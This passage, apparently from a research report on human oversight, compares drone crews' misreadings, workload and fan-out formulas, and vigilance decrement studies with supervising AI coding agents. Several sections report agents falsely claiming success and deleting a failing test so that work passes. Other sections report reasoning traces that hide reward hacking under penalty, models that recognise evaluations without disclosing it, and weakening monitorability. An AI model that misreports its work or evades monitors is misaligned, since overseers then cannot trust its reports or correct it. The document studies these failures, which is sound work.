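The child in the Kabul video is easy to see once one knows a child was there. Said acknowledged to reporters that the child was visible but far from obvious to someone watching in real time. In *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight* (1975), Fischhoff gave people accounts of historical events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those who knew the ending judged it more likely than the others did, even when asked to answer as if they did not know it.

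We therefore cannot conclude that an attentive crew would have recognized the civilians. Like the accident records, these cases leave out missions that ended well, so we also cannot tell how much harm viewers' expectations cause in general. The cases also do not show that a sharper picture would have prevented either strike. It might have revealed the children, or it might have given the viewers more details to interpret as they already expected.

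Records made at the time are less affected by hindsight. The Uruzgan screener reported a child before anyone knew the outcome, so the evidence that this information was lost does not depend on a later viewer's judgment of the video.

Controlled experiments can also show whether people overlooked something or never had it on the screen. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists did not report seeing it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it. The miss rate does not carry over to drone strikes, because a child is highly relevant to a strike and the gorilla was irrelevant to the search for nodules. The experiment does show that experts can look directly at a visible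 object and not notice it when they are searching for something else.

### When the agent writes the account

Unlike a camera, an AI agent writes part of the record of its own work. The surrounding software records the agent's commands, tool results and file changes, but the model writes the reasons, progress reports and closing summary. The misunderstanding that causes a mistake can therefore also shape the report on it, whereas a camera's blind spots do not depend on whether the crew has understood the mission. An agent that wrongly concludes it has fixed a fault will say that the fault is fixed, even with no intention to deceive.

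An agent's overseer is therefore more like the commander in Uruzgan, who depended on the Predator crew's description of the video, than like the crew, who could watch it themselves. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that human oversight is meaningful only if the person "can independently see into the loop".

Every summary leaves things out, which is dangerous when a missing step would have changed the overseer's decision. Suppose a developer asks an agent to get a program to pass its tests, and the agent deletes the one test that fails. The summary "All tests now pass" would be true but would omit the deletion, which the developer needed to know about. Using several agents creates more chances for such omissions. Mitchell and colleagues note that when separate models plan, carry out and evaluate the work, their interaction can obscure critical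 information before a person sees any output.

The same paper describes a form of distortion called tool hallucination, in which an agent invents a tool, calls a real one with the wrong settings or misrepresents a tool's output. An overseer can detect misrepresented output by opening the software's own record of it, but only if they have some reason to look.

People can misread a trace even when it is complete and accurate. The developer who released code in an unfamiliar language because it "looked legit" had read every line. Microsoft researchers have used Magentic-UI, a prototype agent that browses the web, to test how well people find mistakes in traces.

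### False reports of success

The largest body of evidence on false reports comes from Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. They analyzed logs that developers had made public, covering 20,574 sessions with coding agents across 1,639 software projects. Some developers used an agent built into a code editor, and others gave an agent instructions from a command line.

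The researchers looked for episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to what the agent had done. A language model, GPT-5.4, read the sessions and proposed 29,896 episodes. In a second pass, the model checked whether quotations from the conversation supported each one, and kept 16,118. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine. The model then labeled every episode with one or more types.

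Inaccurate self-reporting accounted for 22.58% of the episodes, or about 3,640. It was the third most common type, after violating a developer's explicit constraint (38.33%) and misunderstanding what the developer wanted (26.95%). Typically, the agent said that a feature worked, or that an upload, test or deployment had succeeded, and the developer's next message showed otherwise. Tang and colleagues observe that agents reported partial or unverified work as complete. In about 28% of these cases, the agent also broke an explicit constraint, for example by reporting that it had met a condition when the required file was missing.

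These percentages cover only episodes that developers objected to, so they do not show how often agents' reports are false. An agent may make many accurate reports for every false one. The data also omit false reports that nobody noticed or that developers fixed without objecting. The missing cases include silent defects, for which a false report matters most because nothing else reveals the error.

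To fit the sessions into the model's input, the researchers cut the middle out of long agent turns, keeping as few as 500 characters per turn in the longest sessions. The model could not determine a cause for 48% of the inaccurate self-reports. A log can show that a claim was wrong without showing whether the agent skipped a check, misread its result or ran it on the wrong thing.

False reports and faulty code occurred in the same session 1.2 times as often as chance would predict. Reports are therefore less trustworthy when the work is bad, which is a problem for anyone who reads only the report. Among the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, the agent corrected itself unprompted in only 3%, and the developer had to object in 91%. The harm was usually modest, limited to wasted effort and lost trust in 90.5% of all episodes.

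Between February 2025 and April 2026, the overall rate of episodes per developer message fell, while the share involving inaccurate self-reports rose. The rising share does not mean that these reports became more frequent, because episodes as a whole became rarer. Part of the rise may come from a change in the sample. Command-line sessions were concentrated in the later months, and inaccurate self-reports made up 27% of episodes in those sessions, compared with 20% in code editors. The share still rose within each group, but not by a statistically significant amount.

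### Reasoning that does not match the behavior

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This text is another output of the model, and it can leave out what determined the answer, even though it looks like a record of the process behind the action. Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, it mentioned using the hint in its reasoning only about one time in four, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026).

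An agent's reasoning can be valuable evidence even when it is incomplete. Naru News also describes a 2025 OpenAI experiment in which an agent ended tests early so that its work appeared to pass. An automated monitor that saw only the agent's actions caught 60% of these cases, while one that also read its reasoning caught 95%. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) likewise concludes that monitoring reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. An admission of misconduct in the reasoning is strong evidence, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the agent behaved well.

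Training can make a model more likely to leave things out of its written reasoning. In October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended, had accidentally been applied to the model's written reasoning. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) present this accident as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes there.

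According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), open discussion of shortcuts, measured by hacking-related wording in the reasoning, fell by 61% over the course of the run. Over the same period, features of the solutions that suggest hacking rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

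If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. The hacks that the model mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80, while the unmentioned ones would have risen from about 11 to 46. Someone tracking only the wording would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. In a similar run where the penalty could no longer see the reasoning, Google found that mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

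A model may also need to write out less of its reasoning as it becomes more capable. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing out any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model tested solved problems that would take about 6 minutes, according to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). A model that can reason this much without writing can also make consequential decisions that never appear in its trace.

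In another of the institute's tests, researchers told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网科技 notes that AISI gave no figures for how often models leave content out of their reasoning in ordinary use.

Models also leave things out without being instructed to. *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from the policy institute IAPS, cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11%. If a model does not mention something, then, a reader cannot infer that it failed to notice it. The gap does not prove concealment, since a model may simply have no occasion to mention what it has recognized.

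Jordan Taylor, a researcher at the institute, wrote in a personal comment on an earlier AISI report that AI systems that deliberately do bad things can usually be caught, for example through their reasoning or because they admit it. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the properties that catching them depends on were weakening faster than they had anticipated.

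## Workload and how many aircraft or agents one person can supervise

An overseer who cannot rely on an agent's own account has to check the record behind it, which takes time and effort. The workload depends on the person's capacity as well as the task, so the same trace is more work for a tired developer, or one new to the program, than for a rested expert. Each aircraft or agent adds decisions, interruptions and details to remember, so workload limits how many one person can supervise.

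The most widely used measure is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Hart and Staveland introduced in *Development of NASA-TLX* (1988). After a task, people rate six things on a scale from 0 to 100:

- mental demand,
- physical demand,
- time pressure,
- how poorly they think they performed,
- effort,
- frustration.

In the original version, people also pick, from each of the 15 pairs of these scales, the one that contributed more to their workload. A scale's weight is the number of times they pick it. Suppose an overseer rates mental demand 80, time pressure 70, effort 60, frustration 40, performance 30 and physical demand 10, and picks them 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 times. The score is (5×80 + 4×70 + 3×60 + 2×40 + 1×30 + 0×10) / 15, or about 65. Many researchers skip the weights and take a plain average, which here is about 48, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

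A total score also does not show which demand has changed. For example, an agent might reduce a developer's effort but add time pressure. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) recommends analyzing each scale separately in research on coding with AI.

The questionnaire records how demanding the work felt, which can differ from other measures. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), an experiment on understanding code, AI help made the task feel easier but raised measured workload, regardless of the size of the code or the developer's experience. According to the paper, workload rose because developers still had to understand the code and also had to manage the AI, comparing its output with their own understanding.

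Researchers can measure an operator's spare capacity by adding a second task, without asking how the operator feels. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, by Olsen and Goodrich, describes an experiment in which people did mental arithmetic while steering a robot. Those steering a more autonomous robot did much more arithmetic.

Too much work harms supervision because attention to one vehicle leaves less for the others, so problems go unnoticed or wait too long. Too little work also harms it, because long watches are boring and a person who rarely has to act can lose track of what the machine is doing, and then has to work it out when something fails.

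Utilization, the share of time a person is busy with a task, is a rough measure of workload. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance fell significantly once utilization exceeded 70%.

### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of vehicles or agents one person can supervise without leaving any of them waiting too long. Olsen and Goodrich calculated it for robots from two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after the person turns to something else. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person then needs to get it working well again.

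Each robot goes through a cycle that lasts NT + IT, and it needs the person for a fraction IT / (NT + IT) of that cycle. Dividing the person's whole attention by this fraction gives the number of robots:

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

The 1 stands for the robot that the person is dealing with while the others run.

Suppose a coding agent runs unattended for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention. Its fan-out is 12/3 + 1 = 5. The overseer spends 3 minutes on each of the other four agents and returns to the first just as it stops. This schedule keeps the overseer constantly busy and works only if no two agents need help at once. To stay under 70% utilization, the overseer could spend at most 10.5 minutes of each 15-minute cycle on the agents, which is enough for only three of them.

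The overseer may also need more than three minutes if they have forgotten what the agent was doing. If regaining context adds 2 minutes, fan-out falls to 12/5 + 1 = 3.4. The overseer can then supervise only two agents while staying under 70% utilization.

Olsen and Goodrich divided an interaction into four parts: choosing which robot to attend to, regaining context, planning what the robot should do, and turning the plan into a command. They thought regaining context was probably the largest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots become. It takes longer with more robots, because a person can keep only a few situations in mind. Interaction time therefore grows with fan-out, and a time measured with two agents will be too low for six.

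Software can choose the next robot for the person, but switching still takes effort. Olsen and Goodrich warn that it may even take more effort, because the person does not know why the software chose that robot. Displays can help by showing what the person would otherwise have to remember, such as what lies behind a robot whose camera faces forward.

### Time spent waiting for help

The basic formula describes a person who notices every problem at once. Cummings and Mitchell added two delays. Queueing time (WQ) is how long a vehicle waits while the person is busy with another one. Unnoticed time (WU) is how long it waits because the person does not realize that it needs help. With these delays, the formula becomes:

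fan-out = NT / (IT + WQ + WU) + 1

In an experiment that measured delays, 12 people each supervised four simulated drones sent to attack air defenses. Most of them had military or flying experience. The drones followed planned routes, and the participants had to change the plans when targets or threats changed. Everyone completed one 30-minute session with 7 such changes and another with 13.

| What the drone was waiting for | Average time |
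|---|---|
| The participant to notice that it needed help | 263.7 s |
| The participant to finish with another drone | 35.0 s |
| The participant to work out and send a solution | 81.5 s |

Participants took more than three times as long to notice a problem as to solve it. The time before they noticed made up 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Typically, a drone kept circling because the participant had forgotten to order an attack, or flew into a threatened area while the participant did nothing.

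Adding the delays lowered the predicted fan-out for the harder session by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The drop was 36% with the most automated version, in which the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the participant vetoed it within 30 seconds. Automating these steps shortened the delays but did not stop participants from overlooking drones that needed a new plan.

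Another version was meant to prevent overload by highlighting busy periods in advance and suggesting ways to spread out the work. In the harder session it contributed to overload, because participants became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones, which then waited in longer queues.

Only three people used each version, so the differences between versions are uncertain. The software also counted time as unnoticed whenever a drone needed help and the participant was inactive, which could include time spent thinking about the problem.

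If an agent in the earlier example also waited an average of 4 minutes before the overseer noticed it, the new formula would give 12/(5 + 4) + 1 = 2.3. The overseer is free during those 4 minutes, so 2.3 agents would not fill the overseer's time. The formula counts delay as if it were work because a drone that waits too long may crash or miss its target. When an agent has merely paused to ask a question, waiting usually only delays the work, so a higher number may be acceptable. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit, not an exact prediction.

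### How many vehicles people have managed

According to Cummings and Mitchell, people in simulation experiments each controlled from 1 to 12 aircraft. The number depends largely on how much of the flying the person has to do.

In *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity* (2002), Ruff, Narayanan and Draper had 12 people search for targets using one, two or four drones. The participants tried manual control, software that waited for their consent before acting, and software that acted unless they objected. The software that waited for consent had some clear performance advantages over the other two. More automation is therefore not always better, even when one person supervises several aircraft.

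Cummings and Guerlain tested larger numbers in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007). In their simulation, 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight and redirected them to urgent new targets. With 16 missiles, their performance and situation awareness were significantly worse. The missiles flew themselves and needed a person only to assign new targets, so a limit somewhere above 12 does not apply to drones that need closer supervision.

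Under Part 107, the US Federal Aviation Administration's rules for small drones, a remote pilot may fly only one aircraft at a time unless the agency grants a waiver. Companies that stage drone light shows use such waivers to fly hundreds of aircraft on a fixed program. In August 2025, the agency proposed separate rules, Part 108, for flights beyond the pilot's sight. These would let one person oversee several highly automated aircraft.

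### What fan-out leaves out

Fan-out can rise without more work getting done. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time. If the agent in the example worked at half speed, it would run for 24 minutes between interactions, and fan-out would rise from 5 to 9. But the overseer would still start one stretch of work every 3 minutes, or 20 an hour.

The formula also treats the vehicles as identical and independent. Coding agents often change the same files or need each other's results, and one may be fixing a typo while another changes a database. Their behavior is also less stable than the vehicles'. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents which adapt and delegate work to other agents increase their supervisor's load and leave less time to intervene. The paper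 is a review of testing practices and did not measure supervisors' load.

The most serious omission is errors that trigger no alert. Neglect time ends when performance drops below an acceptable level, but a person or system has to detect the drop. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that moves quickly toward its target but is heading into a dead end. It is doing well if judged by speed, but it will have to turn back. Similarly, an agent may write code quickly on a false assumption. If it finishes with a silent defect and reports success, the overseer will count the whole run as acceptable in the calculation.

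Neglect time also depends on trust. Olsen and Goodrich found that people who trusted a robot less intervened sooner, which shortened its measured neglect time. An overseer who trusts agents too much will therefore appear able to supervise many of them, or any number if the overseer never checks them.

Careful checking can reduce fan-out to less than two. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Anthropic that Claude produces about 3,200 words for a single user task, and an average reading speed of 238 words per minute. At that speed, reading it all would take more than 13 minutes. If the agent in the example produced that much in each 12-minute run, and the overseer read every word, fan-out would be about 1.9. Someone supervising five such agents would leave most of their output unread.

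### Running several coding agents

Long and colleagues first interviewed 14 experienced users of coding agents at Microsoft. Eight of them usually ran three sessions at once, often because they did not want to sit idle while one agent worked. All 14 said that coordinating and monitoring the sessions took effort.

Switching between agents caused several problems. One developer concentrated on one window and, by the time they returned to another, could not remember or find what they had told that agent to do. People who turned away from a task even briefly often missed updates from other sessions. They most consistently missed errors and requests for clarification, which needed a prompt response. Another developer found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the work in sequence would have.

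The researchers then built ParallelPilot, a tool that runs alongside existing coding agents. It plans which tasks can run in parallel and warns when two would change the same file. It also summarizes each session in a log, and a dashboard highlights agents that have finished, stalled or asked a question.

Sixteen developers, nearly all with limited experience of running agents in parallel, tried ParallelPilot. Each had 20 minutes to complete six small programming tasks with it and another 20 minutes to complete six tasks in a different project without it. The order varied between participants.

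| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticing when an agent finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

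Throughput rose by 63%, and participants ran about one more agent at their peak. The differences in the last two rows were not statistically significant. The true gain in speed may have been larger, because 14 participants finished all six tasks with the tool and had nothing left to do. Six of the eight who used ParallelPilot first also said they later applied what they learned from it when working without it.

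Judging by the ratings, the tool seems to have reduced unnoticed time, the largest delay in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment. But participants did not have to review code, and the researchers checked only that each completed task corresponded to a change in the program. They did not measure how many errors participants caught. Participants may therefore have worked faster partly because they checked less. When asked which setup made the output easier to verify, nine participants saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose working without it.

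Several participants said they understood the work less well with ParallelPilot. One was "less likely to ask follow-up questions in the terminal", and another described "giving up my internal representation" of the work. Two said that switching between sessions without the tool had forced them to reconstruct what each agent was doing, which refreshed their memory. So some of the effort that ParallelPilot removed had helped them maintain situation awareness. Less bookkeeping and less scrutiny have the same effect in the fan-out formula, since both shorten interaction time.

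The short sessions may also have understated the difficulty of switching between agents. Remembering what three agents are doing is easier in a 20-minute session than over a working day with meetings and other interruptions. ParallelPilot combined planning, logging and alerts, so the experiment cannot show which of them helped.

### The load of checking

Handing work to an AI changes the kind of effort people make. Developers surveyed at two points in time for *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) consistently said that AI reduced the effort of routine programming and described a shift from writing code to supervising it. One developer interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) found the work harder with AI because they were accountable for the result and felt they had to check it line by line.

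In *When Help Hurts*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this checking. Sixty people solved three Python tasks under four conditions: with AI suggestions in the code editor, with a chat window, with a structured form for giving the AI instructions, and without AI. The same language model produced the help in all three AI conditions, so differences between them came from the interface.

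The researchers combined five signs of checking and repair into an index of verification load:

- failed runs,
- the time before the program first compiled,
- the amount of code rewritten,
- pauses,
- switches between activities.

AI help lowered reported workload, sped up the work and improved correctness. But stress and fatigue increased over the course of the tasks, and the effort of checking the AI's output (verification load) statistically accounted for part of the increase. Verification load also varied with the interface and task complexity. An assistant can therefore make each task feel easier while the checking it requires gradually tires the person.

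The evidence linking checking to fatigue is weaker than the evidence from comparing interfaces, because the researchers assigned the interfaces but not the amount of checking. Failed runs or long pauses may be signs of a difficult problem that would have been tiring anyway. Participants also worked with one assistant on small programs, mostly in a single session. Someone supervising several agents has to check each one and regain context when switching between them, so a workload rating taken after one short task could miss much of the strain.

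## The vigilance decrement and the detection of rare failures

People can miss more anomalies as a session goes on, even when they have little to do. This decline is called the vigilance decrement. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth first measured it in the laboratory in the 1940s, after the Royal Air Force asked for help with lapses among its radar operators.

In Mackworth's clock test, a pointer moved around a blank dial one small step per second and occasionally made a double step. Participants had to report the double steps, which came about 12 times per half-hour, or once in every 150 movements. They caught about 85% of them in the first half-hour and about 75% in the second. Detection then fell more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session.

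The vigilance decrement is a decline in performance within one session, which distinguishes it from fatigue and boredom. Fatigue is a reduced capacity for work that may come from lack of sleep or a week of long shifts, so a tired pilot can perform badly from the first minute. Boredom is a feeling, and a bored person may still catch every signal. All three can occur together in drone crews. Predator crews can work shifts of up to 12 hours and spend most of that time watching and waiting, according to MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag*.

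### Why detection falls

Psychologists have proposed many explanations. Three of them make different predictions about hits, false alarms and what would help.

| Explanation | Why people detect less | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Depleted resources | Close watching is hard work and uses up mental capacity faster than it recovers | Sensitivity falls, especially on demanding tasks, and rest restores it |
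| Mind-wandering | A monotonous task lets attention drift | People respond slowly or not at all for short periods, and more varied work helps |
| Stricter criterion | People learn that signals are rarer than they expected and want more evidence before reporting one | Hits and false alarms both fall while sensitivity stays the same, and knowing the true rate in advance helps |

Since researchers first applied signal detection theory to the vigilance decrement, they have disagreed about whether it reflects a stricter criterion or lower sensitivity. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, describes two experiments from 1963 with conflicting results. Broadbent and Gregory found that people adopted a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell.

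Part of the disagreement came from differences between tasks. In 1979, Raja Parasuraman had people listen for target sounds for 45 minutes, with either 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Hits and false alarms fell in every condition, as expected if listeners adopted a stricter criterion. Sensitivity fell only when the sounds came quickly and listeners had to compare each one with a remembered loudness. Demanding displays were also worse in a Federal Aviation Administration experiment from the same decade, in which 48 men watched a simulated radar screen for two hours. Those watching 16 targets took longer and longer to notice critical signals, while those watching 4 or 8 did not slow down.

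See and colleagues (1995) combined 138 conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in most of them, with a moderate median effect size of 0.55. Thomson and colleagues (2016) objected that many such results could be artifacts of easy tasks. If people make almost no false alarms at the start, a stricter criterion can lower only their hits, and d′ will then falsely indicate a loss of sensitivity. In their own experiment, participants watched for names of four-legged animals. The researchers added names of other animals, which people more often mistook for targets. When they compared only these names with the targets, the criterion became stricter but sensitivity did not fall.

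Mind-wandering can produce a similar illusion. Suppose an overseer notices 80% of anomalies and objects to 10% of normal actions, which gives a d′ of 2.12 and a c of 0.22. If the overseer then stops paying attention for a quarter of the time and reports nothing during those lapses, the hit rate falls to 60% and the false-alarm rate to 7.5%, giving a d′ of 1.69 and a c of 0.59. The overseer appears less sensitive and more reluctant to object, although neither has changed while they are watching. When Román-Caballero and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed a large data set with a method that separates out such lapses, they found evidence for lapses instead of falling sensitivity.

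*The vigilance decrement* concludes that no single explanation covers every case and that several causes often operate at once. The most consistent finding is that people adopt a stricter criterion for reporting a signal over time. One likely reason is that they at first overestimate how often signals will appear, then adjust. Craig's (1978) analysis of 30 published studies strongly supported this account.

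### Rare targets that people miss from the start

A person can also miss most anomalies in the first few minutes, before any decline sets in. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search pictures of objects for tools. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

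The gap in detection between common and rare items is larger among players of Airport Scanner, a mobile game that imitates baggage screening. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of this gap may come from a lack of practice, since players had seen the rarest items less often and may not have known what to look for.

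Cox (2026) notes in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* that when targets are rare, people usually miss a larger share of them and raise fewer false alarms. This suggests that people want more evidence before reporting a target and stop searching sooner. Some misses are simpler slips. In one experiment, observers who could correct their last answer caught many of their own mistakes, which they had probably made by falling into a rhythm of answering "no" too quickly. Someone who approves an agent's command by habit may notice the error just as quickly, but by then the command may have run.

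To distinguish the vigilance decrement from the effect of prevalence, an experimenter has to keep prevalence constant and compare the same people, or randomly assigned groups, early and late in a session. A low hit rate at the start suggests an effect of prevalence, poor displays or lack of skill, and only a further fall during the session is evidence of a vigilance decrement.

### Four hours with little to do

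In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013), participants supervised several simulated vehicles on a quiet four-hour mission, and the software required their input every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010), a thesis supervised by Cummings, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail.

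Hart tested 39 people in groups of three and obtained complete data from 30. Each person had four vehicles that searched a map for hidden targets, tracked them and destroyed the hostile ones. The vehicles took almost an hour to cross the map, and only one new target became available each hour. Participants could talk, eat, read, use their phones or browse the internet on a second screen. The best performer would win a $250 gift card.

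Hart classified participants' activity from video recordings. On average, they concentrated on the mission 34% of the time, watched it while doing something else 22% of the time, and were distracted 44% of the time. Concentration fell during the first three hours and then levelled off.

The mission required participants to be busy about 2% of the time, but they averaged 11%, mostly by ordering extra searches and revising plans. The busier participants found and destroyed targets faster, but they also tended to interrupt the automated tracking, which worked better when they left it alone.

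Attention was only weakly related to performance. The best performer concentrated on the mission 75% of the time. The second-best did almost as well despite spending two hours in a political debate, during which he looked back at the mission about 42 times an hour. Two of the top eight were distracted for about 70% of the session. The five worst performers destroyed no hostile targets.

Cummings and colleagues conclude that people can manage distraction by switching their attention efficiently. Whether this works depends on what they have to notice. Someone who looks back every minute and a half can catch a request that stays on the screen, but would miss most of Mackworth's double steps, which were over in a second. A quick look would also miss a silent defect in an agent's code, however long it stayed there.

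The experiment provides little evidence for or against a vigilance decrement in detection, because each person had only four targets, too few to measure how hit rates changed over time. Cummings and colleagues report that reaction times to events raised by the software generally fell over the four hours. If so, people responded faster while paying less attention, perhaps because practice outweighed any decline.

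### Two hours of surveillance images

In an experiment published in 2019, researchers at the University of Central Florida and the US Air Force Research Laboratory measured accuracy over time as 131 students supervised four simulated drones for two hours. The students had to deal with about two events a minute.

In the harder of two surveillance tasks, software marked tanks in a picture for attack, and the student had 20 seconds to authorize or refuse the strike. Friendly and enemy tanks differed only slightly in dimensions and gun barrel length. In the easier task, students counted green diamonds among other shapes and confirmed or corrected the software's count. The software was right 86.7% of the time for one group and 60% for the other.

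The table gives the change in accuracy on the tank task compared with the first 15 minutes, in standardized units. By convention, 0.2 is a small change and 0.8 a large one.

| Minutes into the session | More reliable software | Less reliable software |
|---|---|---|
| 15–30 | −0.79 | −0.29 |
| 30–45 | −0.01 | +0.05 |
| 45–60 | −0.09 | −0.62 |
| 60–75 | −0.47 | −0.53 |
| 75–90 | −1.02 | −1.04 |
| 90–105 | −0.37 | −1.99 |
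| 105–120 | +0.12 | +0.17 |

With the less reliable software, accuracy was fairly stable for 45 minutes, fell for the next hour and recovered in the last 15 minutes. With the more reliable software, the fall was smaller and shorter. On the counting task, students did about as well in the second hour as at the start, or only slightly worse.

The sustained decline began later than in Mackworth's experiment, in which detection had already fallen in the second half-hour. Students could see their drones nearing the end of their routes, which the researchers think prompted a final effort. Depleted resources alone do not easily explain a recovery without rest. The students also rated their workload at only about 36 out of 100, and after 45 minutes they let more pictures time out unopened. The researchers therefore suggest that motivation fell as resources slowly ran down.

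The researchers had expected tired students to rely on the software more, but on the tank task the students agreed with it less over the two hours. This decline was clearest with the less reliable software. However, the software was wrong at least once in every seven or eight pictures, which gave the students regular reasons to disagree. An overseer whose agent almost never proposes anything dangerous has fewer reasons to disagree.

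Each 15-minute period contained only seven to nine pictures of each kind, and some pictures may have been harder than others. Accuracy on the counting task dropped in the second and fourth periods in both groups, which a gradual decline in attention does not explain. The researchers reported overall accuracy, so the results do not separate sensitivity from the response criterion.

Doing several things at once does not prevent attention from declining. In *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, Rann and Almor (2025) had 123 people across two experiments follow a moving target with a steering wheel while pressing a pedal for every letter except X that appeared on another screen. Each session lasted about 12 minutes.

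In the second experiment, which gave people more practice beforehand, steering became steadily less accurate. Responses to letters slowed when the letters came every few seconds but not when they came about once a second. The ability to tell X from other letters improved at first and then levelled off. Rann and Almor think participants were overloaded at the fast pace, under-stimulated at the slow one, and shifted effort between the tasks according to what seemed worthwhile. Performance could therefore have appeared to decline, improve or stay the same, depending on the measure used. In the first experiment, 80% of the letters required a response, so these results are better evidence about staying engaged in busy work than about noticing rare failures.

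### A dangerous command among routine prompts

In Anthropic's experiment, 1,053 paid testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted among their approval prompts. This looks like a vigilance decrement in people overseeing an AI agent, but it may not be one. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where approving a planted command did not run anything dangerous. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the study measured.

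Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated monitor blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

The decline accounts for few of the misses. If testers had refused 17% of the dangerous commands throughout the session, they would have caught about 179 instead of 143, and the additional 36 are only 4% of the 910 they missed. Whatever made the testers approve the other commands was already present early in the session. One possible cause is the prevalence effect, since each tester saw only one dangerous command among many routine ones.

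It is also unclear how much of the decline came from time spent working. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic does not explain how it chose when to show the command or how many testers were in each group. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have had different tasks or clicked through prompts faster. They may also have become used to prompts that all looked alike. Such habituation depends on repetition more than on time, so changing how the prompts look might help more than a rest.

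An approval prompt also differs from the signals in most vigilance experiments because it stays on the screen until the person responds. In 1971, Broadbent concluded that detection does not decline over time when signals remain visible. Testers could not have missed a prompt by looking away for a moment. They must have left it unread, read it without recognizing the danger, or recognized the danger and approved it anyway.

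The published figures don't include refusals of safe commands, so it is not clear whether testers became worse at telling unsafe commands from safe ones or only more reluctant to object. If they refused 3% of safe commands throughout, d′ fell from about 0.9 to 0.2, a large loss of sensitivity. If that rate instead fell from 3% to 0.5%, d′ stayed the same and only their criterion for objecting changed. Adjusting that criterion could help in the second case, but in the first, testers would need clearer information or more sustained attention.

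The setting may also have lowered the hit rate. A command that would be disastrous on a developer's own computer does less damage in an environment built for a study, so some testers may have understood the command and not cared. But knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic published the results to justify replacing most approval prompts with its monitor. That does not make the count wrong, but the hit rate depends on the testers, environment and commands the company chose.

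The high approval rate in ordinary use is weaker evidence of inattention than it appears. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, an overseer who refused every dangerous command and no others would approve 99.9% of prompts, more than the 97% that Claude Code users approve. The same users often reject plans, so they are willing to object when they find something to change.

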